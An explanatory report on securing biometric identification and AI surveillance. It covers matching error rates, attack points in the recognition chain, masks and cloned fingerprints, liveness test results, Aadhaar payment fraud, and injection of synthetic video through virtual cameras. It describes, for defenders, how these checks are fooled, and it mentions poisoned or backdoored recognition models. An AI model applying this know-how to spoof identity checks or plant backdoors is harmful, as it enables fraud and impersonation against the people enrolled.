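# Securing biometric identification and AI surveillance against manipulation

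## How biometric and surveillance systems work, and who might manipulate them

Biometric identification is the automated recognition of people by bodily or behavioural traits, most often fingerprints, faces or irises. Police forces began filing fingerprints on paper in the late nineteenth century, and for decades clerks and examiners compared them by eye. Software now does most of that work, and governments rely on it in national identity schemes, border gates, benefit payments and voter registers. AI surveillance applies the same software to people who have not asked to be identified. Networked cameras film a street or station, and a trained model finds the faces in the footage and checks them against a list.

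Biometric and surveillance systems make accidental errors at rates that engineers can measure. Those rates are a poor guide to how a system will perform when someone deliberately tries to manipulate it. Accidental errors still matter to security because they determine how many honest people are sent to the manual procedures that an attacker would like to use.

### One face, from camera to decision

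When someone uses a government phone app to prove their identity, the camera takes a picture, and software finds the face, crops it and rejects images too dark or blurred to use. A liveness check, formally called presentation attack detection (PAD), then estimates whether a live person is in front of the camera or a photograph, screen or mask. Next, a neural network converts the image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, none of which stands for the nose or the eyes on its own. Its developers trained the network on many labelled photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produced lists that were close together and pictures of different people produced lists that were far apart.

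A server holds the man's template, which is the embedding from the day he registered. It compares the new embedding *u* with the template *v* and computes a similarity score, commonly the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Two good pictures of the same face score close to 1. If the score reaches a threshold the operator set beforehand, the system reports a match, and the application using it opens the account, prints the card or releases the ballot paper. If the score falls short, the person tries again or uses the fallback, usually an official who checks a document. Fingerprint systems work the same way, though many compare the points where ridges end or fork.

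Biometric matching needs a threshold because two photographs of the same face never produce quite the same numbers, whereas a typed password is either right or wrong. *Measuring Strength of Authentication* (2015), a discussion draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as the difference between probabilistic and deterministic data.

Four operations use this chain, and they differ in what the system compares with what:

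- Enrolment creates the template and ties it to a name. Many registers search for the newcomer among the people already enrolled, a step called deduplication, to catch anyone registering twice.
- Verification (1:1) compares a person with the one record that they claim as theirs.
- Identification (1:N) searches a whole database of N people for someone who may have made no claim at all.
- Live watchlist search runs an identification for every face that passes a camera, against a list of people whom the operator is looking for. Nearly everyone searched for is absent from the list, and most will never know that the search took place.

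### Error rates and the threshold

Two kinds of mistake are possible in a single comparison. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own record that it wrongly rejects. For a threshold *t*,

$$\text{FMR}(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \text{FNMR}(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{same person})$$

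Comparisons between different people usually score low and comparisons of the same person usually score high, but the two ranges overlap because strangers can look alike and a bad photograph may not resemble the person in it. Raising *t* rejects more strangers but also more genuine users, and lowering it accepts more of both. A vendor who quotes only one of the two error rates therefore tells the buyer very little, because any system can reach an FMR of zero by rejecting everyone.

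NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4; Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, July 2025) require identity services working for US federal agencies to achieve, in verification, a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1 in 100 or better. No demographic group may fare more than 25% worse than the whole population. If the overall FNMR is 0.006, for instance, no group's may exceed 0.0075. Services must consider groups defined by sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and must meet the limit with one fixed threshold for everybody. Other organisations may adopt the guidelines voluntarily. In July 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, released criteria for auditing against the new revision, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

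An FNMR of 1 in 100 is low for an app, but in an election where 10 million legitimate voters each take one fingerprint check, it means that 100,000 of them fail. They all need a fallback in which an official decides by hand.

The FMR has a different weakness. Testers measure it by comparing people who aren't trying to resemble one another. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), an IBM research report, distinguishes these "passive" false accepts from "active" ones, in which an impostor tries to imitate someone or picks a victim who is easy to imitate. An FMR of 1 in 10,000 therefore doesn't limit how often someone wearing a good mask will succeed. It also doesn't limit the overall success of someone who can try many victims. An impostor who tries his own unaltered face against 10,000 different accounts can expect about one match and has a 63% chance of at least one, which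 is why limits on repeated attempts matter.

A second trait improves matters at a price. Bolle and colleagues give the arithmetic for two checks, *a* and *b*, when a person must pass both:

$$\text{FMR} = \text{FMR}_a \, \text{FMR}_b, \qquad \text{FNMR} = \text{FNMR}_a + \text{FNMR}_b - \text{FNMR}_a \, \text{FNMR}_b$$

If two checks each just meet the NIST limits and their errors are independent, requiring users to pass both gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100 million but turns away almost 2% of genuine users. Requiring them to pass only one of the two turns away just 1 in 10,000 genuine users but doubles the FMR of a single check.

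### Searching ten million records

Identification makes the false match problem far worse, since each search gives chance resemblance N opportunities. The measure here is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of database searches for an absent person that wrongly return someone. If the comparisons are independent, a search comes back clean only when all N of them do, so

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

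Suppose a matcher has a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a hundredth of the NIST limit for verification. Searching a register of 10 million people for someone who is not in it would produce an average of 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 false matches. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) would be about 99.995%, so almost every such search would wrongly return at least one person.

NIST allows identity services to run such searches only if the FPIR is at most 1 in 1,000. When the FPIR is small, the FMR is roughly FPIR/N, so meeting this limit on this register requires an FMR of about 1 in 10 billion. The two combined checks above have an FMR of 1 in 100 million, which is about 100 times too high and yields an FPIR of about 9.5%.

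A system that meets the limit can still make false matches. Ten million people form about 50 trillion pairs, so comparing every pair at a false match rate of one in ten billion would wrongly match about 5,000 pairs of different people. Temoshok and colleagues therefore forbid a service to refuse anyone's enrolment because of a search result until a person has reviewed it. They mention twins as the obvious case of a false match.

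Twins also show where the formula is weak, because comparisons in a real register are not independent. A national register includes many siblings and cousins, whom a test on strangers' photographs leaves out, and this pushes the true rate up. But false matches also tend to concentrate on certain people. Bolle and colleagues borrow the term "lambs" from speech research for enrolled people whom others can easily pass for. Where errors cluster this way, fewer searches go wrong than the average FMR would suggest, but the same people are falsely matched repeatedly. The formula therefore gives an order-of-magnitude estimate and should not replace a measurement. NIST wants the FPIR tested on a gallery of at least 90% of the operational size.

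Operators can shrink N by searching only part of the register, such as women born in a certain decade. Bolle and colleagues warn that this lowers false positives but sharply raises the chance of missing a true match. Filtering by birth date is also easy to evade in deduplication, because the applicant usually supplies the date. If a person registering a second time gives a birth date in a different decade, the software won't search the part of the register that holds their first record.

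Watchlists are much smaller than registers, but the cameras run many more searches. For example, a watchlist of 10,000 names and an FMR of one in a million give an FPIR of about 1%. In a station where 50,000 people pass in a day, that produces about 500 false alerts. If ten people on the list walk through and the system finds nine, about 98% of the alerts are false. Raising the threshold until the FMR is one in 100 million reduces the false alerts to about five, but the system will also miss some of the nine. How far an operator can raise the threshold depends on the quality of the pictures, which is worse from a camera on a pole than from a passport booth.

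### Where an attacker can intervene

Engineers have studied the weak points of this chain for 25 years. *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) lists eight in a fingerprint system, from a fake finger on the sensor to an override of the final decision. A year later, Bolle and colleagues at IBM extended the list to eleven by adding the enrolment office, its link to the database, and the application that the biometric check protects.

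| Point in the chain | What an attacker does there |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor | Shows it a fake, such as a mask or artificial fingerprint |
| Link from sensor to software | Feeds in stored or synthetic images |
| Embedding or feature software | Replaces it with a version that gives out chosen features |
| Link to the comparator | Swaps the features on the way |
| Comparator | Forces the score up or down |
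| Result | Overrides the score or the match decision |
| Link from database to comparator | Changes the template on the way |
| Enrolment office | Registers an invented or stolen identity |
| Link from enrolment office to database | Substitutes another template |
| Template database | Alters, adds or deletes records |
| Application | Gets in without passing the biometric check |

The 2015 NIST draft includes a redrawn map, also with eleven points. It credits the IBM work and the committee then drafting ISO/IEC 30107-1, the international framework standard on presentation attacks. The new map separates tampering with a component from tampering with the data that the component passes on. The draft proposes scoring each defence and adding up the scores, and it cautions against letting many defences in one part of a system hide the lack of any in another.

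That caution also applies to the standards. The current edition of ISO/IEC 30107-1 covers only attacks at the capture device, the first row of the table (ISO/IEC, 2023). The second row, injection of false images behind the camera, got a European test specification, CEN/TS 18099, only in November 2024. *Injection attack*, a talk by the specification's editor (Carta, 2025), places CEN/TS 18099 and the planned international standard ISO/IEC 25456 at the second of nine attack points, and shows that neither these nor 30107 cover the other seven. ISO/IEC 19792 covers security evaluation more broadly but leaves requirements on databases and communication channels to other documents (ISO/IEC, 2025). Even a sound certificate for liveness detection can therefore have no bearing on whether a clerk can edit the watchlist. Ordinary computer security has to protect the parts these standards leave out,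 through encryption, access control and logs that the clerk cannot alter.

In the early maps, an attacker must break into the embedding software and replace it. A trained neural network gives an attacker other options, because the genuine software can give wrong answers while running exactly as installed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference classification of such attacks (AI 100-2), divides those on predictive models into three classes. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a deployed model so that it gives a wrong output, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In poisoning, the attacker controls some of the data, or the model itself, during training and so plants errors that surface later. Privacy attacks extract information from a finished model, such as whether a given person's photograph was in the training set.

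What an attacker can do depends on access. Vassilev and colleagues classify access by whether the attacker can control the training data, its labels, the model, its source code or the inputs at the time of use, or can only send queries and read the answers. An attacker with only query access can still attempt evasion and several kinds of privacy attack. A hidden backdoor usually requires control of both the training data and the later input, which must contain the trigger, although someone who controls the source code can also plant one. They also point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs like those cryptographers have for some ciphers, so the evidence for most defences is that they have worked in tests so far. Their classification leaves out conventional break-ins, so a biometric system needs the older maps as well.

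### Attackers and their aims

The table shows who might exploit these weak points and why. It matches five kinds of attacker with six aims and gives a typical method for each combination.

| Aim | Person at the sensor | Insider | Supplier | Network intruder | Operating state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonate someone | Wears a mask or artificial fingerprint | Approves a failed match by hand | Plants a backdoor that accepts a trigger | Injects false video | Issues its agents genuine records in false names |
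| Evade recognition | Disguises the face | Ignores or deletes an alert | Ships a model that misses a chosen face | Cuts or replaces a camera feed | Exempts its own people from the search |
| Add or delete a record | Enrols twice under two names | Enrols people who do not exist | Uses maintenance access to the database | Writes to the database | Strikes groups off the register |
| Frame someone | Leaves a trace with a copied trait | Attaches another person's template to a name | Plants a false match for a chosen face | Alters footage or logs | Puts an opponent on the watchlist |
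| Cause failure | Damages the sensor | Sets the threshold too high | Withholds a licence or an update | Corrupts templates or overloads servers | Sends too few machines to chosen districts |
| Discredit the result | Fools a machine in public | Leaks doctored records | Hides a flaw that later comes out | Leaves visible signs of a break-in | Alleges fraud and withholds the logs |

Most research has focused on the attacker at the sensor, who has the least access to the system. How dangerous this attacker is depends on supervision. A guard at a border gate may notice a mask, but in a remote check the sensor is the attacker's own phone, and there is time for many attempts. A malicious user can modify that phone, as NIST's 2015 draft notes, and so gain some of the network intruder's powers.

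Insiders are harder to guard against by design. Every large system needs operators who can overrule it, if only because some people have no usable fingerprints, and Bolle and colleagues concluded that no measure inside the system can in principle eliminate abuse of that power. Insiders can also collude with outsiders. In the IBM group's example, an intruder and the supervisor of an enrolment centre, working together, can easily create a new identity that every later check will accept as genuine. Better matching does not prevent this, because the template really does belong to the person at the camera.

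Suppliers and their subcontractors choose the training data and write the updates, even if they never touch the running system. A government that buys a finished model often cannot inspect the data or the updates.

Attacks in the bottom row of the table require the least technical skill. An attacker can discredit an election or a prosecution without changing any records if the operator cannot show that nobody changed them. Unlike defences against the other attacks, defences against these consist mostly of evidence that outsiders can check.

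The state that operates a biometric or surveillance system can also manipulate it, but most security guidance assumes that the operator is honest and the threat comes from elsewhere. The state sets the match threshold, appoints the insiders, picks the supplier and keeps the logs. It can meet every accuracy limit in the NIST guideline and still put a journalist on a watchlist or drop a district's voters from the register. Any check on the state has to come from someone it does not control, such as a court, an independent auditor or voters who hold a paper record.

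## Fake faces and fingers shown to the sensor

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows an object to the camera or scanner and needs no access to the software. Against face recognition, the cheapest option is a photograph of the victim, printed on paper or displayed on a tablet. A video on a screen adds movement, and a mask adds three-dimensional shape. A flexible silicone mask that covers the whole head adds both. Against fingerprint scanners, attackers use artificial fingers or thin overlays made of materials such as latex, silicone, gelatin or wood glue.

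Most of these attackers want to pass as a particular person. Others only want to avoid being recognised, for example because they are on a watchlist or are enrolling a second time. Their fake doesn't have to resemble anybody, so even an ordinary surgical mask can work. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST test by Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), found that software checking for impersonation generally caught more fakes than software checking for evasion, even when both examined the same fakes.

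### What gives a fake away

Paper is flat and reflects light differently from skin. A screen emits its own light, and its pixel grid can interfere with the camera's, leaving faint bands across the picture. A silicone fake has the right shape but scatters light differently from living tissue, especially in the near infrared. A cast of a fingertip tends to blur the pores and ridge edges and lacks the moisture of a live finger.

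Passive PAD looks for such traces in a picture or video that the camera has already taken, without asking the user to do anything special. The detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples of live people and fakes. It can therefore pick up on anything that happened to separate the two groups in training, including the edge of the tablet or the hands holding up the photograph. Ngan and colleagues found signs of this. With the edges and hands in view, the ten best algorithms all missed fewer than 1% of prints and screens at a setting that flagged 1% of genuine pictures. When the view was close enough to hide them, which an attacker can arrange by holding the photograph closer to the lens, the best algorithm missed 0.5% and the tenth-best about 6%.

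Active PAD requires the user to respond in real time, such as by blinking or turning their head. A printed photograph can't do this, and a recorded video will match the request only by luck. Some apps instead change the colour of the phone's screen and check how the face reflects it. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes both methods. An attacker using a real-time face swap can follow instructions to blink or turn, which is one reason active checks are less secure than they used to be.

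Extra hardware helps with both approaches. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to return from each part of the scene, so it can tell a flat picture from a head. A near-infrared lamp reveals differences between skin and materials that look like it in ordinary light. A border agency can build this hardware into its gates, but a government app has to work with whatever camera the applicant's phone has.

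### Measuring a liveness check

A liveness detector gives each sample a suspicion score *q* and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold *t*. It can fail in two ways. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that it wrongly accepts as live, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people that it wrongly flags as fakes:

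$$\text{APCER}(t) = P(q < t \mid \text{fake}), \qquad \text{BPCER}(t) = P(q \ge t \mid \text{genuine})$$

Moving the threshold lowers either the APCER or the BPCER and raises the other, as with false matches and false non-matches. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an automated border gate, with many honest travellers and few staff, should limit the BPCER first, while a bank protecting accounts should limit the APCER first.

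A fake that passes the liveness check must still match the victim's template. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor fakes that pass both the liveness check and the comparison. For a given set of fakes, it can't be higher than the APCER, and it may be much lower. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for the latest round of a fingerprint liveness contest that began in 2009. JIIOV Technology's entry accepted 27.3% of fakes as live, but only 16.5% of all fakes also matched the victim. A university team's entry had an IAPAR of 0.22%, but it also rejected 99.7% of genuine users.

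Temoshok and colleagues require US federal identity services that collect biometrics remotely to keep this combined rate, the IAPAR, below 0.07 in tests that follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023. When the applicant is physically present, the operator must check the finger or face for materials that don't belong there. This inexpensive check would defeat many overlays and masks, provided the operator is attentive and honest.

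Seven percent is a fairly lenient maximum for remote checks. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 52% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a very good mask may pass nearly every time and a poor one never. But unless the service limits attempts, an attacker at home can easily find out which kind he has.

### From the 2023 tests to the Rally

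In a 2023 NIST test, Ngan and colleagues ran 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of nine kinds of fake and 21,000 images of genuine people. At a setting that flagged 1% of genuine pictures, the best algorithm missed none of the flexible silicone masks, which sound like the hardest fakes to detect. At the same setting, the best algorithm missed 13% of another kind of fake, which NIST did not name, and catching 99% of those fakes meant flagging at least 20% of genuine people. No algorithm was best at everything, but adding up the scores of four of the more accurate ones beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation. To do this, a buyer would have to license and run four products.

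NIST tested software on stored pictures. In a 2024 trial at its Maryland Test Facility, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested six active and 15 passive systems with live users. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, two systems of each type stopped every attack, while one system missed 88% of the printouts and screens. The active systems' error rate for honest users was 9% among people aged 18 to 45 and 20% among people over 45.

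The most informative results so far come from that trial's successor, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which DHS ran in 2025. Vendors published their scores in March 2026. According to Paravision (2026), one of those vendors, the rally involved 18 systems, 645 volunteers of varied backgrounds, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A consisted of printouts and screens, class B of masks and cutout photographs, and class C of fakes that were expensive or needed special hardware. The testers ran the 12 passive systems on samples they had already collected, while real users went through the whole capture process with the six active systems. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure, and it published the scores under code names, which vendors were free to reveal.

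According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive systems met at least the threshold for not flagging genuine users (BPCER), but only one, Paravision's, met the threshold for catching fakes (APCER). Of the six active systems, three met at least the APCER threshold and two met the BPCER threshold, but only Idemia Public Security's met every threshold.

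| System | Track | APCER | BPCER | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds of processing |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | under 20 seconds for the whole transaction |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the whole transaction |

Identy.io's system let no fake through in any class but exceeded the 5% BPCER threshold by one percentage point. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's announcement, reports a BPCER of 3.4% on Android and about 6% on iPhones.

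The APCER figures are worst cases, not averages over all attacks. Incode, whose passive system came second on this measure, explains that DHS published each system's result for the single kind of fake it handled worst, within its worst class. A system that stopped every fake of three kinds and missed 13% of a fourth would show 13%. This makes Paravision's 1.7% more impressive.

Paravision's product chief concluded that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option, but the results support that only for Paravision's own product. The next-best passive system had an APCER about eight times as high, and half of the active systems met the threshold, compared with one in 12 of the passive ones. The company also describes its system as ten times faster than the best active one, but that compares software run time on a stored picture with the time a person needs to complete the whole process. Identy.io's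 product is labeled "active" but requires no gestures such as blinking or head-turning, so its success may owe more to its control over how the phone takes the picture.

### Bad light

The Rally's 0.5% is unlikely to hold everywhere. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies of 634 volunteers, taken in September 2024. The vendors had set their systems to flag about 1% of genuine users. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems flagged fewer than 3% of genuine users on all three phones. Only four did so when an app took the selfies without staff help, and only one did so in near darkness.

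Some error rates were far above average. One system flagged no genuine users in office light, but it flagged 66% of those photographed with an iPhone 14 in low light and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung phone in the same low light. Howard and colleagues' statistical model of the data predicts that a typical system's BPCER would rise from 1.4% in office light to 5.4% in low light.

The tests measured only errors with genuine users, so the one system that performed well in every condition isn't necessarily the best, since a detector that accepts everything would also do well. It is probably best to improve the capture first, with an app that tells people to find better light before it runs the check.

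### A million applicants and a hundred fakes

As with watchlist alerts, most alarms from even an excellent liveness detector are false when attacks are rare. Suppose that a million genuine people apply to a government service along with 100 attackers carrying fakes, and that the detector has the Rally's best passive scores, a BPCER of 0.5% and an APCER of 1.7%. Then

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 = 5{,}000 \text{ genuine people flagged}, \qquad 100 \times (1 - 0.017) \approx 98 \text{ fakes caught}$$

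Of about 5,098 alarms, 98 are real, or roughly one in fifty. That proportion depends mainly on the BPCER and the number of attackers, and catching the last two fakes would hardly change it. At the Rally's BPCER threshold of 5%, the same service would flag 50,000 genuine people, and about one alarm in 500 would be real. If there were 10,000 attackers instead of 100, with the BPCER still at 0.5%, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real.

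An alarm is therefore poor evidence against the person who triggered it. If the service treats it as proof of fraud, it will refuse about 5,000 honest applicants (in an election, voters) to stop 98 attackers. The sensible response is to let the person try again in better light and then have a human check. At ten minutes each, reviewing every alarm would take about 850 hours of staff time, which isn't much for a million applicants. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder. A reviewer who has just cleared fifty honest people in a row has good reason to expect the next to be honest too, and an attacker with a convincing story can exploit that.

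### Cloned fingerprints in India

Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, gives each enrolled person a number linked to their biometrics. Its payment system lets people withdraw cash by giving this number and pressing a finger to a scanner, which is useful in villages where bank branches are scarce. Inc42's *UIDAI Introduces Fingerprint 'Liveliness' To Curb Fraud In Aadhar-Enabled Payments* (2022) reported about 5 million payment machines and 1.1 billion transactions in the financial year to that point.

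Thieves in the state of Karnataka downloaded thumbprints and Aadhaar numbers from the department that registers property documents, according to Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks*. The department had published the same prints that were used elsewhere to verify identity, so the thieves did not need to break into the Aadhaar database. They made copies of the prints that the scanners accepted, and withdrew money without the victims' knowledge. Police in Kolkata traced other cases to land deeds on property websites.

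In 2022 the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, added a first liveness feature to the payment machines through a software update. In 2023 it introduced a stronger check of its own design. A decent copy of a finger reproduces its minutiae, the ridge endings and forks that many systems compare. India's Ministry of Finance told Parliament that the new check uses machine learning on both the minutiae and the image of the finger, so the software has more to judge than the minutiae alone. Some banks also let people use their face instead of a finger. UIDAI declined to explain how it had developed the software, according to Biometric Update's *India deploys fingerprint liveness detection to combat Aadhaar payment fraud*, and outsiders can't assess the check without its error rates. At a BPCER of 1%, 1.1 billion transactions would produce 11 million false alarms,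 many of them for people trying to withdraw their own cash.

Later reports differ. Biometric Update's *India pushes liveness detection to biometric devices to cut payments fraud* says that refund claims fell during the 2023 rollout, but some fraud continued. Its *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud* says that by early 2024 the home ministry was warning Parliament that withdrawals with "dummy fingers or rubber fingers" were rising, and the central bank was planning further measures. These accounts could both be true. Only victims who notice the fraud claim refunds, and thieves may have moved to machines without the update or learned to make better copies. There is little public evidence since then, so it is unknown how much fraud the new check prevents.

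An inspection rule like NIST's would help here only if the agent running the payment machine is honest. An agent involved in the theft can look away or press the copy to the scanner himself.

### Does certification prove anything?

Vendors of liveness detection advertise certificates, but sceptics have a good case that these prove little, because laboratories test with well-known fakes. ISO/IEC 30107 sets out how laboratories should test and report, but it defines neither levels of attack nor pass marks, as Paravision explains in a comparison of the Rally with commercial testing. The best-known laboratory, iBeta in the United States, therefore set its own. To pass, a product must typically stop every fake in the test, but it may often reject up to 15% of genuine users, and iBeta publishes only that the product passed.

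Even a product with a perfect test score may let some attacks through. FaceTec, another vendor, reports that its product stopped all of about 1,500 attacks with six kinds of fake in a 2018 iBeta test. If the attacks were independent, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). If the laboratory also used each kind equally often, the limit for any one kind is about 1.2%. The result sets no limit on the failure rate for kinds of fake that were not tested.

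The Rally's results also support the sceptics. Identy.io and Paravision had both scored 0% on both error rates in iBeta tests, but at the Maryland facility Identy.io recorded a BPCER of 6% and Paravision an APCER of 1.7%. Incode's updated models passed iBeta's most demanding level with no errors a few months after the Rally, but it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the change of test.

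Testers reply that a well-designed test doesn't let vendors prepare for it. Howard and colleagues note that developers can train on public collections of fakes, which inflates their scores on those collections, so evaluators have to gather new data or keep their own private. In 2023, NIST also withheld the names of the attacks. Ngan and colleagues wanted to discourage vendors from tuning their products to specific fakes, and noted that real attackers don't announce their methods either. All of the fakes in that test had appeared in public documents, so developers could have built defences against them. Most still did badly on several, which suggests that a test with known fakes can be quite hard to pass.

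Keeping the test fakes secret stops vendors from tuning their detectors to them, but testers can still only include fakes they have thought of. The LivDet2025 competition gives an idea of how much that matters. Its organisers supplied no training data and tested the entries on both conventional casts, made with the finger owner's help, and copies made from prints that people had left behind, which is closer to what a thief would have. JIIOV's detector missed about 7% of the conventional casts and between 46% and 49% of the copies made from left-behind prints. Only three systems competed on contact scanners, so the exact figures may not carry over to other products, but Orrù and colleagues conclude that the general problem of unfamiliar fakes "remains unresolved".

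Detectors can fail as badly on new equipment as on new kinds of fakes. The one entry for phone-camera fingerprints was at least 95% accurate on three phone models whose images its developers had used for training. On a fourth model, which they had not trained on, it flagged more than 90% of genuine fingers as fake.

A certificate shows only that one version of the product, on particular devices, stopped particular fakes on a certain date. It can't exclude a backdoor, since a detector with one would behave normally on every fake in the laboratory. A buyer learns more from a test like the Rally, which publishes error rates and includes failures, and more still from a trial with its own users and their phones. Temoshok and colleagues require federal identity services to have independent bodies periodically test their matching and attack detection, assess performance in conditions close to real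 use, and publish the results.

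## Synthetic video fed in behind the camera

A liveness check that catches every mask and tablet can still fail if the images it examines didn't come from the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker, usually working on his own phone or computer, replaces the camera's output with other images before it reaches the matching software. An injected video lacks the traces that a mask or screen leaves when a camera films it. According to Carta, attackers switch to injection because good liveness detectors easily spot a screen, while a video sent straight into the data stream loses little or no quality.

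The liveness check can then judge only the face and its movements. A real-time face swap, which lays a victim's face over the attacker's in live video, gets these mostly right because a live person is underneath.

In May 2025, Brazil's federal police acted against a gang that had gained access to about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the government's login for public services. *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025) reports that the gang used deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks. The 3,000 figure is not a count of injection attacks, because masks are worn in front of the camera and deepfakes can be either injected or shown to the camera on a screen.

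### The way in and the false content

Standards writers distinguish the injection method, which is how the attacker gets images into the stream, from the injection instrument, which is the images themselves.

The simplest method is a virtual camera, a program that looks like an ordinary webcam to other software but plays whatever video its user chooses. An emulator imitates a whole phone on a computer, including the camera. A more skilled attacker alters the software on a real phone so that it replaces the pictures after the camera has taken them. The draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) lists unmodified recordings, altered ones such as face swaps, and wholly artificial faces as material an attacker can inject.

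The injection route and the video itself need separate defences. A check for virtual cameras works equally well against deepfakes and stolen genuine videos, but only if the attacker uses a virtual camera. A deepfake detector works whatever the route, but it will find nothing wrong with a genuine video of the victim. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, a vendor's report, says a "significant share" of injected material consists of real photos, videos and documents that attackers have obtained.

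The tools are easy to find, though many are poor. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviews 17 face-swap tools and eight injection tools that people discussed or advertised online between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the face-swap tools worked in real time, and three of those could feed a live identity check. The injection tools cost up to about $3,000, and most could not stay in sync with random prompts. The reviewers assessed the face-swap tools from their documentation, without testing them. The sample is also more than a year and a half old, so it probably understates what attackers can do now.

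### How common injection attacks are

Most figures on the growth of injection attacks come from companies that sell defences against them. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) reports a 741% rise in attacks on Apple's mobile devices during 2025. The percentage alone doesn't show how many attacks there were, since increases from 100 to 841 and from 100,000 to 841,000 are both rises of 741%.

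Entrust reports that injection attacks grew 224% by volume but 40% by rate. If both figures cover the same customers and period, the number of identity checks must have grown about 2.3 times (3.24 ÷ 1.40), and most of the increase in volume came from more checks rather than more attacks per check. Better detection also raises the count, since a vendor can only count the attacks it notices.

Repetition makes such numbers look better supported than they are. Carta's talk and the World Economic Forum's review both cite a figure of 783% for 2024, but it comes from one company, iProov. There seems to be no official or academic count to compare it with. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reported that deepfake presentation and injection attacks were the two biometric attack types "considered hardest to mitigate", according to Biometric Update's *EU cybersecurity agency outlines good practices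 for remote identity proofing*. ENISA's judgement is about difficulty, but a government setting an alarm threshold would need to know how many attacks to expect per thousand checks.

### Checking the camera and the phone

A website can test whether a camera is real by changing its settings and timing the response. A physical camera usually needs a moment to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one makes the change in software, or reports a change it hasn't made. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, built a detector on this idea at Verigram, an identity verification company in Kazakhstan. In their example pair of sessions, four of six changes took the real webcam more than 50 times as long as the virtual one.

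Their data came from 30,000 genuine browser sessions and 2,812 attacks. The results were much weaker than the example suggests:

| Virtual cameras missed (APCER) | Genuine users flagged (BPCER) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues consider the first setting suitable for screening users before other checks, but it would flag 146,000 of a million honest applicants. Even these results may overstate how well the model detects attacks. Of the 234 sessions on Linux computers, 225 were attacks, so the model may partly have learned to recognise Linux. However, the team reports noticeably better performance after training on more data.

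This kind of check relies on the browser to report accurately how the camera behaves, even though the attacker controls the computer. It also misses attackers who overwrite the pictures from a real camera.

Device attestation relies on the phone's hardware instead. A protected part of the phone holds a secret key that the owner cannot read, and uses it to sign a statement that the phone is running unmodified software. The server verifies the signature before it accepts any pictures. This assumes that the phone has such hardware, that its manufacturer is trustworthy and that the attacker has found no way to alter the software without changing the statement. Attestation normally covers the phone's software, not each picture. A camera that signed its own output would be better, but Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that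 experts at the European Association for Biometrics think this is unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras have no protection.

Governments could require an app, which can check the phone it runs on far more thoroughly than a web page can. The World Economic Forum's reviewers found that injection tools sometimes got past browser checks but generally failed against modern apps with built-in integrity checks. People without a suitable phone would then need a fallback.

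Protected channels, which encrypt the data and authenticate both ends of the connection, prevent someone on the network from replacing a user's video. They do little to stop the user from submitting fake video, because his own device encrypts whatever he feeds into it.

### Examining the video

Forensic analysis doesn't require trusting the device. A detector checks the video for signs of manipulation, such as a seam around the face, flicker, or mismatched lighting on the face and neck. The method works only if someone has altered the video, and, like liveness detectors, forensic detectors often do much worse on kinds of fakes that weren't in their training data.

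Random challenges guard against prerecorded video. If the service asks for five different gestures in a random order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible sequences, so an attacker with one prepared video is unlikely to have the right one. The ISO/IEC draft suggests more than a hundred possible orders. It also calls for the server to choose the order and encrypt the instructions, since an attacker who controls the phone could otherwise read or change them in advance.

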